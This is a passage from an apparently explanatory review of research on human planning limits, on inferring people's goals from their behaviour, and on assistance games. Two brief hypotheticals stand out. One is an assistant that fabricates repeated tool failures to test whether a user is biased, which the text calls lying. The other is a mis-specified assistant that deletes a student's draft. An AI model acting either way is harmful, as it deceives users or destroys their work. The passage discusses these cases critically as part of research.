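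VOR stands for "value of representation". The person makes her plan on the simplified map but carries it out in the real world, so U measures how well the plan works there. If someone moving a coffee table has left the couch off her mental map, a plan that looks perfect on that map may still make her back into the couch.

Suppose she has to cross a maze in which each step loses her 1 point. Obstacle A blocks what looks like the shortest route, and obstacle B is in a corner that no sensible route passes. Her options are listed below, with made-up numbers.

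| Obstacles on her mental map | Steps needed in the real maze | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | −20 |
| A | 12 | −13 |
| B | 20 | −21 |
| A and B | 12 | −14 |

She should represent A and ignore B. A good route then stays far from A, so the theory predicts that she will be well aware of an obstacle she never approaches. This distinguishes the theory from the simpler idea that people notice what is close to their path.

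Ho and colleagues first had 161 people solve 12 mazes, each with seven movable obstacles around a fixed central wall. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted these ratings, including in versions where the obstacles disappeared once people started moving, so they had to plan the whole route beforehand. In another experiment, 78 people solved mazes with important obstacles far from the best path. They then had to say which of two obstacles had been in the maze. The theory predicted their accuracy and their confidence.

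Memory could reflect what people saw or where they moved instead of how they planned. Ho and colleagues showed the same mazes to 88 people who did an unrelated task, and had 80 others follow a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's path. The theory still helped predict the planners' memories after adjusting for the answers of both groups. In further experiments, participants had to hover over obstacles with the mouse to see them, and the theory predicted which ones they looked at and for how long.

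A more serious rival explanation is that people search a complete map and remember the parts where the search spent most time. Ho and colleagues compared a version of their theory, in which people can revise the mental map while planning, with ten other predictors, including several based on search and several on distance. On each of nine measures of memory and attention, removing their theory from a model that combined all the predictors worsened the fit the most or second most. So neither search nor distance explains everything, though on some measures a rival predictor contributed more than their theory.

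The experiments don't show how people find a good construal. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible construals, and Ho and colleagues' program makes a complete plan for each before choosing, which takes far more work than planning once on the full map. They say their procedure is not meant to describe the steps people go through.

Later studies show that other influences also shape the map. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2023 follow-up on learned biases and a 2025 follow-up by da Silva Castanheira and colleagues on how the properties of visual attention bias the construals people form. Someone who learned to drive in southern California might leave ice off her mental map out of habit, even on a road where it matters, and so use her limited attention poorly.

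### How many moves ahead people look

Board games let researchers estimate how far people look ahead when nothing on the board is hidden and each move has many possible replies. Chess is so complex that individual moves are hard to model, while simple laboratory tasks end after two or three steps. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game as a compromise, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. It has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which play can continue.

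The model player scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and giving each a weight. It then searches ahead from the highest-scoring move. In one example, black has two candidate moves, worth 2.3 and 1.8. The model searches white's replies to the first and finds that the best reply reduces that move's value to 0.3, so it turns to the second. The model also discards low-scoring moves, adds random noise to its scores and sometimes leaves a pattern out of the count.

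Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model to each of 40 people and correctly predicted 40.8% of the moves they had left out of the fitting. They compared it with 22 variants and found that it needed the pattern counts, the search and the oversights to predict people's choices well. The model also predicted how long people took to move (an average correlation of 0.35) and, for ten people, which squares they looked at (0.54). It had not used either kind of data to learn their preferences, so these results support the claim that people really search. A player who only recognised patterns would have no obvious reason to take longer when the model's search is longer.

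A 40.8% success rate is hard to judge on its own, because the same person may play differently in the same position. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* therefore compares the model with trained networks, as Oh and Gobet suggest. Kuperwajs and colleagues say comparisons like this have led to additions to the model, such as a bias in opening moves and different decisions near the end of the game.

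Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their ratings rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale that chess players use, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. Their estimated depth of search rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Deeper search accounted for about 36 points of the improvement and fewer oversights for about 46, while their weighting of the patterns did not improve. Among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games on a phone app, depth also rose and oversights fell, and their weighting of the patterns improved too. Longer thinking time did not explain the deeper search in either group.

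When 30 other people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they searched deeper with the longer limits, as expected if depth measures computation, but they did not play better. According to the model, oversights were more frequent at the longest limit and cancelled the benefit of the extra search. If that is right, the extra effort was wasted, although an experiment of this size could have missed a small benefit.

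The estimates of four to six moves are less certain than the finding that planning depth increases with experience. They are higher than players' own reports and some earlier findings. The model's later moves are also much vaguer than its first few, and it often keeps searching after its decision is settled. A version that stops once further search is unlikely to change the decision gives lower estimates, but depth still increases with experience. Estimates for chess also vary. In the classical studies, top players' average depth was between 3.6 and 5.4 moves, while another study found 13.8 for grandmasters.

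*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people who are new to a game simulate it quickly and without much depth. It compares an "Intuitive Gamer" model with an "Expert Gamer" model that searches about five moves ahead, a depth taken from experienced four-in-a-row players. Depth estimates from practised players may therefore be a poor guide to how someone fills in an unfamiliar form.

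### Matching the depth to the problem

Someone who always planned four moves ahead would be using their limited planning ability poorly, because some problems need one step of planning and others need eight. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, gave people 90 puzzles on their phones. They had 60 seconds per puzzle to trace a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem. In others, this led to a dead end, and the solver had to plan a path through as many as eight gems at once.

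Eluchans and colleagues built eight planners that differed only in depth, the number of gems they considered at a time. They tested the planners against the number of gems each person collected before first turning back. At each of the eight difficulty levels, the planner that most often matched people best had just enough depth to solve the puzzle. A planner that adjusted its depth in this way fitted better than any with a fixed depth.

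This is evidence against a fixed planning depth, but it is limited. The analysis covered only the 65 of 160 recruits who had attempted at least 80 puzzles, and they may have been unusually good or persistent. When Eluchans and colleagues allowed for random moves, a model with adjustable depth no longer fitted reliably better than one with a fixed depth of eight gems. Puzzles that needed more depth also required more randomness in the model (correlation 0.6). People seem to have planned further ahead on harder puzzles, but less well.

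It is also unclear how people could know the right depth before solving the puzzle. They may get a rough impression of it from the map. Or they may start with a short search and extend it until they find something that works, which would match the minimum depth without their choosing it. Eluchans and colleagues consider both possibilities but can't tell which is right.

Participants also preferred points with many well-connected neighbours, even when these were not on the shortest path. Of seven measures, this kind of connectedness best predicted where they went, and the shortest path predicted it worst. These detours are mistakes by the standard of an all-knowing planner, but keeping other routes open is sensible for someone who hasn't worked out the whole route.

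People can also save effort by sticking to a route they know. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* cites a 2023 study by Lancia and colleagues, who found that people looking for shortcuts balance the travel time they would save against the mental effort of departing from a learned default path. The information-cost formula behind the softmax choice rule can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose habit alone would lead someone to take her usual route 90% of the time, and each minute saved adds 1 to κU. The odds that she takes a shortcut saving m minutes are

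(0.1 / 0.9) × exp(m)

She takes a shortcut that saves two minutes 45% of the time and one that saves five minutes 94% of the time.

### Plans that stop at a loss

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) reports the clearest case of people using their limited planning ability badly. Participants moved between six boxes on a screen, with two possible moves from each, and planned sequences of two to eight moves. Each move won or lost a known number of points. Some moves lost 140 points for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. The largest gain, 140 points, sometimes came after one of these large losses.

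From one of the boxes, a participant with three moves left could lose 70, lose another 20 and then win 140, for a total of 50. The best route that avoided the large loss had a total of −20. But if she stopped thinking as soon as she came to the large loss, the first route would look like −70 and she would choose the second. Huys and colleagues call this pruning, because it cuts off a branch of the tree of possible plans. If she prunes with probability g and counts whatever she hasn't considered as zero, the first route seems worth

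−70 + (1 − g) × 120

on average. This is less than −20 when g is above 58%. If the large loss is 100, pruning with a probability above 33% is enough to put her off the better route.

When the loss was 140, both routes came to −20, so pruning saved effort without losing points. Participants in this group avoided the large loss. With smaller losses, participants still pruned even though they lost points by doing so. They could follow a good route through a large loss when they had only three moves to plan, but they tended to avoid that route when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move sequence.

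Huys and colleagues compared several explanations of people's choices. A model that searched every sequence to the end matched 77% of the choices. Letting the search stop at random improved the fit, and letting it stop more often after a large loss improved it again. The second improvement distinguishes pruning from a general failure to look ahead. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, did not fully explain the pruning.

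The best model agreed with 91% of choices, but it also had to include a preference for boxes that had been rewarding in the past. From one box, a small loss of 20 usually opened the way to the large gain. With a single move left, participants couldn't reach that gain, and the other move would have won 20. They still took the losing move about 40% of the time, apparently because it led to a previously rewarding box. A limit on planning depth can't explain this mistake, since looking one move ahead was enough to avoid it.

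Huys and colleagues found that fitting the three groups separately did not improve the model after allowing for the added complexity. People therefore seem to have pruned about as readily when it lost them points as when it did not. A resource-rational planner would have pruned less when the gains that followed a loss made it worthwhile to look further. Huys and colleagues instead describe pruning as a reflex. They also found that people with more symptoms of low mood, below the level of a clinical diagnosis, pruned more.

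A defender of resource rationality could say that the reflex suits life outside the laboratory, where a large loss is rarely followed at once by an equally large gain. This may be true, but it lets the modeller choose the environment after seeing the behaviour. The defender would also have to explain why people adapted in Mouselab but not in Huys's task. People may plan well within one limit when the task removes others. Mouselab leaves every revealed number on the screen, while Huys's participants had to keep track of partial sums in their heads.

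### Whether planners represent uncertainty

These experiments provide less evidence about whether people hold probabilities in mind. The mazes, the gem puzzles and four-in-a-row have no hidden facts, and their rules are certain. Someone can leave an obstacle off her mental map without any belief about how likely it is to be there. The four-in-a-row model adds noise to players' judgements, but the modelled players don't correct for it, unlike Gabaix and Laibson's patient person.

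Mouselab comes closer, because participants must decide where to look before they know what is there. In the second experiment, every hidden reward had an average of zero in all three settings, so someone who considered only averages would have had no reason to search differently from one setting to the next. Participants must therefore have responded to how widely the rewards could vary. That fits Bayesian planning, but participants didn't need a full set of probabilities to do it. The instructions described the possible rewards, and a rule such as "look where the big numbers are" would produce much the same order of search.

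Results from tasks that involve chance have proved hard to interpret. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the influential two-step task, in which each first choice usually leads to its own pair of options but occasionally leads to the other pair. Suppose a participant chooses left, lands on the pair that usually follows right, and wins. A planner would choose right next time, because it is the more reliable way back to the winning pair, while someone who repeats what worked would choose left again. People seemed to do some of both. But later researchers argued that apparent habit could be planning by someone with false beliefs about the task, and that apparent planning could come from a sophisticated kind of habit.

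### From small games to everyday plans

Laboratory tasks could make people look better or worse at planning than they are in everyday life. Mouselab participants practised one kind of problem many times and immediately saw how each route turned out, whereas someone choosing a pension gets one attempt and waits decades for the result. On the other hand, Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that most experiments are not interesting in themselves and give people little time to learn. They list as an open question whether findings from constrained laboratory studies hold in less constrained settings.

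People who played the phone games for fun also searched deeper with practice, which is some reassurance that the finding holds outside the laboratory. But Wei Ji Ma, who worked on the four-in-a-row study, said in a New York University news release republished by Medical Xpress (2023) that researchers still need to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life. The simulated road-crossing and overtaking tasks that Kim and colleagues modelled begin to make that connection. Models that assumed bounded foresight also predicted people's moves better in those tasks, but the study did not test whether people looked ahead as far as they should have.

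In all these tasks, experimenters specify the goal, the possible moves and where the problem ends, and this may be the hardest feature to carry over to everyday life. The woman who locked herself out had to define the problem herself, and she treated the bus stop as its end. Value-guided construal comes closest to describing her mistake, since the key was missing from her mental map. But Ho and colleagues' participants could discover every obstacle by looking at the screen or moving a mouse over it. To avoid being locked out, she would have had to think of the key with nothing in front of her to remind her of it.

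## Whether goals can be told apart from biases

In a planning experiment, the experimenter sets the goal, so any departure from the best plan reveals something about how the participant plans. An assistant usually isn't given its user's goal, so it has to infer both what she wants and how she goes wrong from her actions, and an error about one can hide an error about the other. If it overestimates how well she plans, it will explain her mistakes by attributing goals to her that she doesn't have.

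### Four explanations of one search

The woman with the lost phone looks in the kitchen, then in her coat, then in the bedroom. Most people would say she wants her phone and is looking in sensible places, but other explanations predict the same steps.

| What she wants | How she chooses each step |
|---|---|
| To find the phone | She takes the step she expects to serve her wish best |
| Not to find the phone | She takes the step she expects to serve her wish worst |
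| Nothing | She follows a fixed routine of kitchen, coat, bedroom |
| To make exactly these moves | She takes the most rewarding step available now |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy for every situation, so it contains all of the person's good sense and all of her biases. An explanation fits her policy π if

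p(R) = π

They prove that every reward function fits every policy. For any R, we can choose a planner that ignores R and always returns π.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows her whole policy. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity that Rawat and Rust describe as a shared difficulty of economics and machine learning, where several reward functions explain the behaviour of someone who plans well. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since doubling all her rewards, for example, doesn't change what she should do. Observing her in enough different environments can remove much of the rest, but it can't show whether she plans well.

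An assistant that picked one of the reward functions that fit its user's behaviour and maximised it could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function it can't rule out. For example, if it knows only that its user loves either tea or coffee and hates the other, it can do no better than toss a coin to choose between them.

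### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right one

Three of the four explanations look contrived, so we might expect a preference for simple explanations to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function.

Suppose the shortest program for the sensible explanation is 10,000 bits long. Running its planner on its reward function produces the woman's policy. A short addition, say 50 bits, can present that policy as a fixed routine with no reward. The fixed-routine explanation therefore needs at most 10,050 bits, and it may need far fewer, because it doesn't have to specify which of her actions were mistakes. The same argument applies to the explanation in which she wants exactly these moves. The program needs only two extra minus signs to describe someone who wants the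 opposite and plans perversely.

The proof shows that the fixed routine and the wish for exactly these moves are about as simple as the simplest explanation of any kind, and that the perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the simplest ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out how much a full account of human bias would have to specify. For example, it would have to explain why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. These judgements aren't part of the policy, so an explanation that includes them has to be longer.

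Small differences in length could still matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the two minus signs take 10 bits, the perverse planner becomes about 1,000 times less likely. But which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language. If the language's built-in search finds the smallest number instead of the largest, the perverse explanation is shorter. Counting small differences in length also doesn't rule out the fixed routine.

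Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult in practice to tell goals from biases using resource rationality, which would explain biases as the best use of limited computation. They also object that this approach would wrongly assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Assumptions that rule out the odd explanations

The flatmate doesn't seriously consider that the woman is trying not to find her phone, and other observers wouldn't either. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough to tell goals apart from biases.

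Every model in this field that infers goals makes such assumptions. Evans and colleagues allowed only a few kinds of discounting, and Reddy and colleagues used tasks with known goals to learn what users believed about the controls. The theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals, but it doesn't establish how much an observer has to assume.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to assume as little as possible. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This counts against a fixed routine, because a routine that fits one maze will usually fail in another, but not against the perverse planner, who adapts to each new maze as well as a good planner does. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what she wants in some of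 the tasks.

They represented the person's planner with a neural network that takes in a maze and a reward function and predicts her actions. When they knew the rewards in some mazes, they first trained the network to reproduce her behaviour in those mazes. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in the other mazes until its predictions matched her behaviour there. When they knew none of the rewards, they trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

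Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people, including optimal planners, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, short-sighted planners, and people who were too confident or not confident enough that their moves would work, each with and without random noise. To measure success, they made an optimal plan for the inferred rewards and calculated what share of the maximum true reward it would collect. The average was 90% when some rewards were known and 86% when none were. When they instead built softmax choices or perfect planning into the network, the averages were 80% and 67%.

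The assumption that people are close to optimal was essential. When the network didn't start as an imitation of an optimal planner, acting on the rewards inferred by the same joint training earned only about 3% of the possible reward. Yet when the walls moved, this version correctly predicted 72% of an optimal planner's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. A model can therefore predict someone's behaviour well while having learned almost nothing about what she wants, as the theorem implies.

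Shah and colleagues describe their results as mixed because a neural network plans only approximately. They compared the network with an exact planner that assumed nearly perfect choices. The table shows the percentage of the possible reward that an agent would collect by acting on each method's inferences.

| Simulated person | Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | Exact planner, nearly perfect choices assumed |
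|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Naive discounter | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Short-sighted | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Optimal, with noise | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Naive discounter, with noise | 98.5% | 47.7% |
| Short-sighted, with noise | 95.6% | 83.4% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. The table supports this for simulated people without noise, but learning did much better for most of the noisy ones. Real people are noisy, so the method looks more promising than that conclusion suggests. But the method had thousands of complete policies to learn from, and the simulated people had the same bias in every maze. Shah and colleagues call a constant bias a strong assumption, since real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

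### A biased user who looks unbiased

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a narrower result about users who misread the outcomes of their own choices. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, they assume that the observer knows how the user makes decisions, but the observer still can't tell whether the user is biased.

Suppose a woman has two search tools. One finds the right answer 80% of the time and the other 40%, but she doesn't know this. She recognises 90% of right answers as right, and she mistakes 30% of wrong answers for right ones. She uses Bayes' rule to learn each tool's success rate from her judgements of its answers. To choose a tool, she randomly draws a success rate for each one from her current beliefs and uses the tool with the higher draw, a method called Thompson sampling. The observer sees which tool she uses each time but not the answers.

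If a tool's true success rate is μ, she recognises a proportion u of its successes and she mistakes a proportion v of its failures for successes, then it seems to her to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

The biased user records a success with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78 for the better tool and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54 for the worse one. An unbiased user whose tools really succeed 78% and 54% of the time would see successes and failures with the same probabilities. If both users start with the same beliefs, they have the same probability of choosing each tool first and of recording a success with it. Whenever their records match, so do their new beliefs, and the same reasoning applies to the next choice. Every sequence of choices therefore has the same probability for both users, however long the observer watches.

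This means an observer who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the user is biased will still think so after seeing a million of the user's choices. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, programs trained to spot the biased user were right 50% of the time.

With these numbers, the bias narrows the gap between the tools from 40 percentage points to 24 but doesn't reverse their order, so the woman will take longer to find the better one. Someone who recognised only 30% of right answers and accepted 80% of wrong ones would think the better tool succeeded 40% of the time and the worse one 60%, and would come to prefer the worse one. Her choices would look just like those of someone for whom that tool really was better.

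The theorem applies only if the observer sees neither the outcomes nor the true success rates. In the simulations, an observer who saw the outcomes could learn which kind of user it was watching. An assistant that can check whether the answers were right is therefore in a much better position to tell goals from biases than one that sees only which tool its user opened.

### Making a user fail on purpose

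The woman with the search tools misreads outcomes at a fixed rate, but confirmation bias gets stronger as people become more confident. If she had it, she would be more likely to see a tool's failures as successes the surer she was that the tool worked.

Biechy and colleagues prove that a user with this bias can get stuck with a worse option forever. In one simulation, the best of four options succeeded 80% of the time. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by choosing worse options.

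The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable if the observer can interfere. Suppose a user is as confident in a tool as if she had seen it succeed five times and fail once, so she puts its success rate at 5/6, or 83%. The observer then makes the tool fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user lowers her estimate to 5/22, or 23%, and is likely to switch. A user whose confirmation bias is so strong that she sees every failure as a success raises her estimate to 21/22, or 95%, and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that, with enough forced failures, the observer can tell the two users apart as reliably as desired, if the user is already confident and the bias is strong enough.

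The proof guaranteed 95% accuracy after 260 forced failures, but in simulations 16 were enough when the observer also made the user stay with the option. When the observer interfered only after the user had chosen the option herself, the test took 27 rounds. Unbiased users experienced fewer forced failures in this version, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1. When the bias was weak, however, this version could fail to reach the required accuracy even within 600 rounds.

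Forced failures also may not reveal a fixed distortion. Suppose a user misses 10% of right answers but never accepts a wrong one. She and the unbiased user who resembles her both see every forced failure as a failure, so their choices still match. If she accepts 30% of wrong answers, she would see about 5 of the 16 forced failures as successes, while the unbiased user would see none. The proof doesn't establish how many rounds an observer would need in that case. It is also unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

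An assistant that used this test would be lying to its user about what happened. Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited, and that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate people and destroy their trust. They recommend low-stakes tests that the user has agreed to and that challenge her belief with real evidence she can check. The fabricated test could also wrongly identify a user as biased. If she has good reason to trust a tool and ignores 16 fabricated failures, she would look biased despite being right about the tool. Some of an assistant's proposals can serve as tests without deceiving the user.

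### What a wrong model of the person costs

Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An assistant that accounted only for hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. It could then delete the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

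The simulations indicate how much reward such errors can lose. When a person was optimal apart from random noise, a network that correctly assumed noise inferred rewards worth 91% of the maximum, while one that assumed perfection reached only 9%. Wrongly assuming that a perfect person was noisy did less harm, lowering the result from 87% to 74%. This agrees with the proof by Ghosal and colleagues that overestimating randomness is safer than underestimating it.

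Extra randomness doesn't help much when someone's mistakes have a cause that the model leaves out. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who tended not to notice ice and tested whether inverse reinforcement learning could explain 100 of her trips. They gave the program her real rewards and let it adjust her randomness, her discount rate and an added bonus for driving over ice. Even the best fit was poor, because a bonus for ice can't fully describe someone who doesn't notice it. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted model mostly crossed one of them, behaved more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

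Even the right model of a person may leave her goals unclear. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study people who don't discount by the same factor at each step, such as hyperbolic discounters and people who count everything within a fixed number of steps and ignore the rest. They prove that such people's behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data and the correct model.

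Their example of a hyperbolic discounter is someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a utility of −1, exercising −16, and the benefit one step later 30. With k = 1, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so she joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home instead.

In a variation on this example, an observer knows β and k but sees only her choices at the gym door, and so cannot tell what her goals are. Using the softmax choice rule, the observer can infer that exercising is worth −1 to her at that moment. This fits an effort of 16 with a later benefit of 30, but it also fits an effort of 1 with no benefit at all. One step earlier, exercising would be worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 in the first case and −1/2 in the second. She would welcome an assistant that held her to her plan in the first case but be annoyed by it in the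 second. With a constant discount factor, moving one step earlier would shrink the value without changing its sign. A third possibility is that she is the patient person with vague forecasts, who also looks impatient.

### Choices that reveal more

A known bias can make someone easier to understand. In an example from *Human irrationality*, a person stands near a hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her move doesn't show which reward she prefers. An optimist risks heading for the larger reward, which shows the observer her preference. But if the observer doesn't know that she is an optimist, her move might mean that she doesn't mind falling into the hole.

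Uncertainty can have a similar effect. An emergency doctor who treats every patient certain to be having a heart attack, and nobody else, could have almost any view of unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that the doctor's uncertain cases are the informative ones. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a heart attack. If the probability of a heart attack is q, the expected loss is (1 − q)c with treatment and q(1 − c) without it. Treatment is at least as good when

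q(1 − c) ≥ (1 − q)c, which simplifies to q ≥ c

If the doctor starts treating patients when the risk reaches 20%, c is 0.2, and the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

The number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many cases are close to the threshold. To find c to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to see

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

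decisions, where p_c measures how common borderline cases are. If all risks between 0 and 1 are equally common, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If borderline cases are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. If there are no uncertain cases, no number is enough.

The method can also handle some kinds of poor decisions. For example, the doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, the same formula applies, with the probability based on just those two measurements. If the observer doesn't know what the doctor ignores, they may still be able to work out both that and c, but this requires further technical conditions and usually many more observed decisions.

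Laidlaw and Russell avoid the problem of the perverse planner by assuming that the doctor prefers right decisions to wrong ones and uses the available information as well as possible. An observer can still confuse goals with biases if the doctor misjudges the probabilities. Suppose the doctor's estimates are pulled towards 50%, as in Enke and Graeber's formula with λ = 0.8, so that a true risk of 20% seems like 26%. A doctor who starts treating at a true risk of 20% then has a c of 0.26 and considers a missed heart attack a little under three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. An observer who assumes the doctor's probabilities are accurate will conclude that the doctor considers it four times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell list the assumption that people maximise expected utility among the method's limitations.

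An observer who knows a person's goal can try to infer their biases instead. Banerjee and colleagues did this for biases in attention, assuming that people leave some things off their mental maps. In their model, the probability of forming a mental map grows exponentially with the sum of its usefulness and the person's bias for or against noticing each kind of object. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases on a small grid and tried to recover each driver's biases from 125 trips.

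They recovered biases about traffic cones and ice well, but biases about parked cars less accurately. Hitting a cone loses a driver 10 points, while hitting a parked car loses 100 and ends the trip. Suppose that noticing a parked car is worth 90 points. A driver with a bias of −20 against noticing it still has a net incentive of 70 points to notice it, and a driver with a bias of −50 has one of 40. Both will almost always notice the car and drive in the same way, so we can't tell from their trips which driver has which bias. If noticing a cone is worth only 9 points, a bias of −20 is enough to make a driver ignore it, which makes the bias easier to detect. In this model, a bias that stays hidden for this reason also does little harm, but it could start to matter on a road where noticing the car is only slightly useful.

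The method also worked in a more realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company. Banerjee and colleagues recovered three biases in which moving vehicles drivers notice, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. However, they generated all this behaviour with the same model they used to interpret it, and assumed they already knew the drivers' rewards. They suggest inferring rewards and attention together as a possible extension, and call tests on human behaviour an important next step.

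An observer who can choose the situation can do better than wait for informative behaviour. The expected information gain of a situation is

uncertainty now − average uncertainty after seeing what the person does

where uncertainty means entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the possible explanations. Suppose the flatmate considers it equally likely that the woman thinks the phone is probably in the kitchen and that she has no idea where it is but would most like to find it there. Watching the search removes none of this uncertainty. The flatmate's offer to check one place for her removes 55% of it on average, if she would always say "kitchen" in the first case and would be equally likely to name any of the four places in the second.

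*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* uses this measure to choose tests of planning. The simulated planners differed in how many steps they looked ahead and whether they remembered the last two or the last five numbers they had uncovered. The two-level tree was again useless, but a tree with five levels removed about 78% of the uncertainty. With it, an observer could identify the right combination 88% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing. Trees with three or four levels gave more information per click, which matters if a test takes up a real person's time. The calculation wasn't needed to find the most informative test here, since choosing the largest tree worked just as well.

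These tests can distinguish a short memory from a short planning horizon because the experimenters set the rewards. A test can distinguish a limit from a goal only in a situation where the two lead to different actions, such as the flatmate's offer.

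## Whether an assistant helps more when it models the user's limits

An assistant can help a user without knowing everything about her. If a woman can't find her phone and her flatmate knows it is in the car, telling her helps just as much whether she has a poor memory or was only distracted last night. A model of the user's limits is useful when it changes what the assistant should do, for example when a very forgetful user needs an instruction and a less forgetful one needs only a reminder.

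### Choosing help under uncertainty

Researchers often describe this problem as an assistance game. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) define it in *AssistanceZero*, a user and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a goal that only the user knows. The assistant sees what has happened so far and tries to maximise the expected value of

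Σ γᵗ R(state, user's action, assistant's action; goal)

where t counts the steps. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version that repeats over many rounds, in which the assistant sees each of the user's actions but never the preference behind it.

If the assistant can predict how the user would act for each possible goal, its problem becomes a POMDP with the goal as the hidden state. A designer can allow for mistakes by adding the user's beliefs and limits to that hidden state. After each of the user's actions, the assistant updates its probabilities by inverse planning and chooses the help with the highest expected reward. Asking a question or making a trial suggestion can also be worthwhile if the user's response might change what the assistant does later.

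### A user who forgets

Zhu and colleagues worked through a complete case in *More Than Irrational*, the paper with the lost-phone example. Their simulated user starts in the hallway of a T-shaped maze, which has a room at the bottom containing an object, such as a ball. She has to see the object, walk up the hallway and turn into the arm that contains a matching one. She earns more for getting there quickly and nothing for a wrong turn.

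At every step, each sighting of the object in her memory disappears with probability θ, the decay rate. A sighting therefore survives n steps with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. At θ = 0.4, a sighting has a 22% chance of surviving three steps, but if she has three sightings of that age, the chance that at least one survives is 52%.

In an ordinary POMDP, a person can update her latest beliefs and discard the observations behind them. This user instead recalculates her beliefs from everything she still remembers:

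belief in a state = P(state | what she remembers seeing and doing)

If she forgets a sighting, her beliefs change as if she had never seen the object. She then chooses an action with the softmax rule, based on these beliefs and a plan suited to her own rate of forgetting.

With a perfect memory, she looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, she collects several sightings before leaving. At θ = 0.7, she sets off, forgets what she saw and goes back to check, which is sensible for her but would waste time for someone with a good memory. At θ = 1, she guesses without looking.

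The assistant infers θ with nested particle filtering. It keeps candidate values for θ and, for each one, a set of simulated memories that a person with that rate might have. After every action, it decays each simulated memory by one step, works out the resulting beliefs and calculates how likely the action would be given those beliefs. It then gives more weight to the values of θ that made the action likely. Suppose the assistant considers rates of 0.1 and 0.7 equally likely, and then the user turns back to check the room. If the probability of turning back is 0.02 at the lower rate and 0.4 at the higher one, the probability that her rate is 0.7 rises to 95%.

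Zhu and colleagues tested this on simulated users with rates from 0 to 1. Compared with the first step, the average error in the estimate of θ was 90% lower by step 45 and 95% lower by step 78. After 100 steps it was below 0.01. In one example with a true rate of 0.4, the method was slow to rule out 0.6 because the two rates can lead to similar actions.

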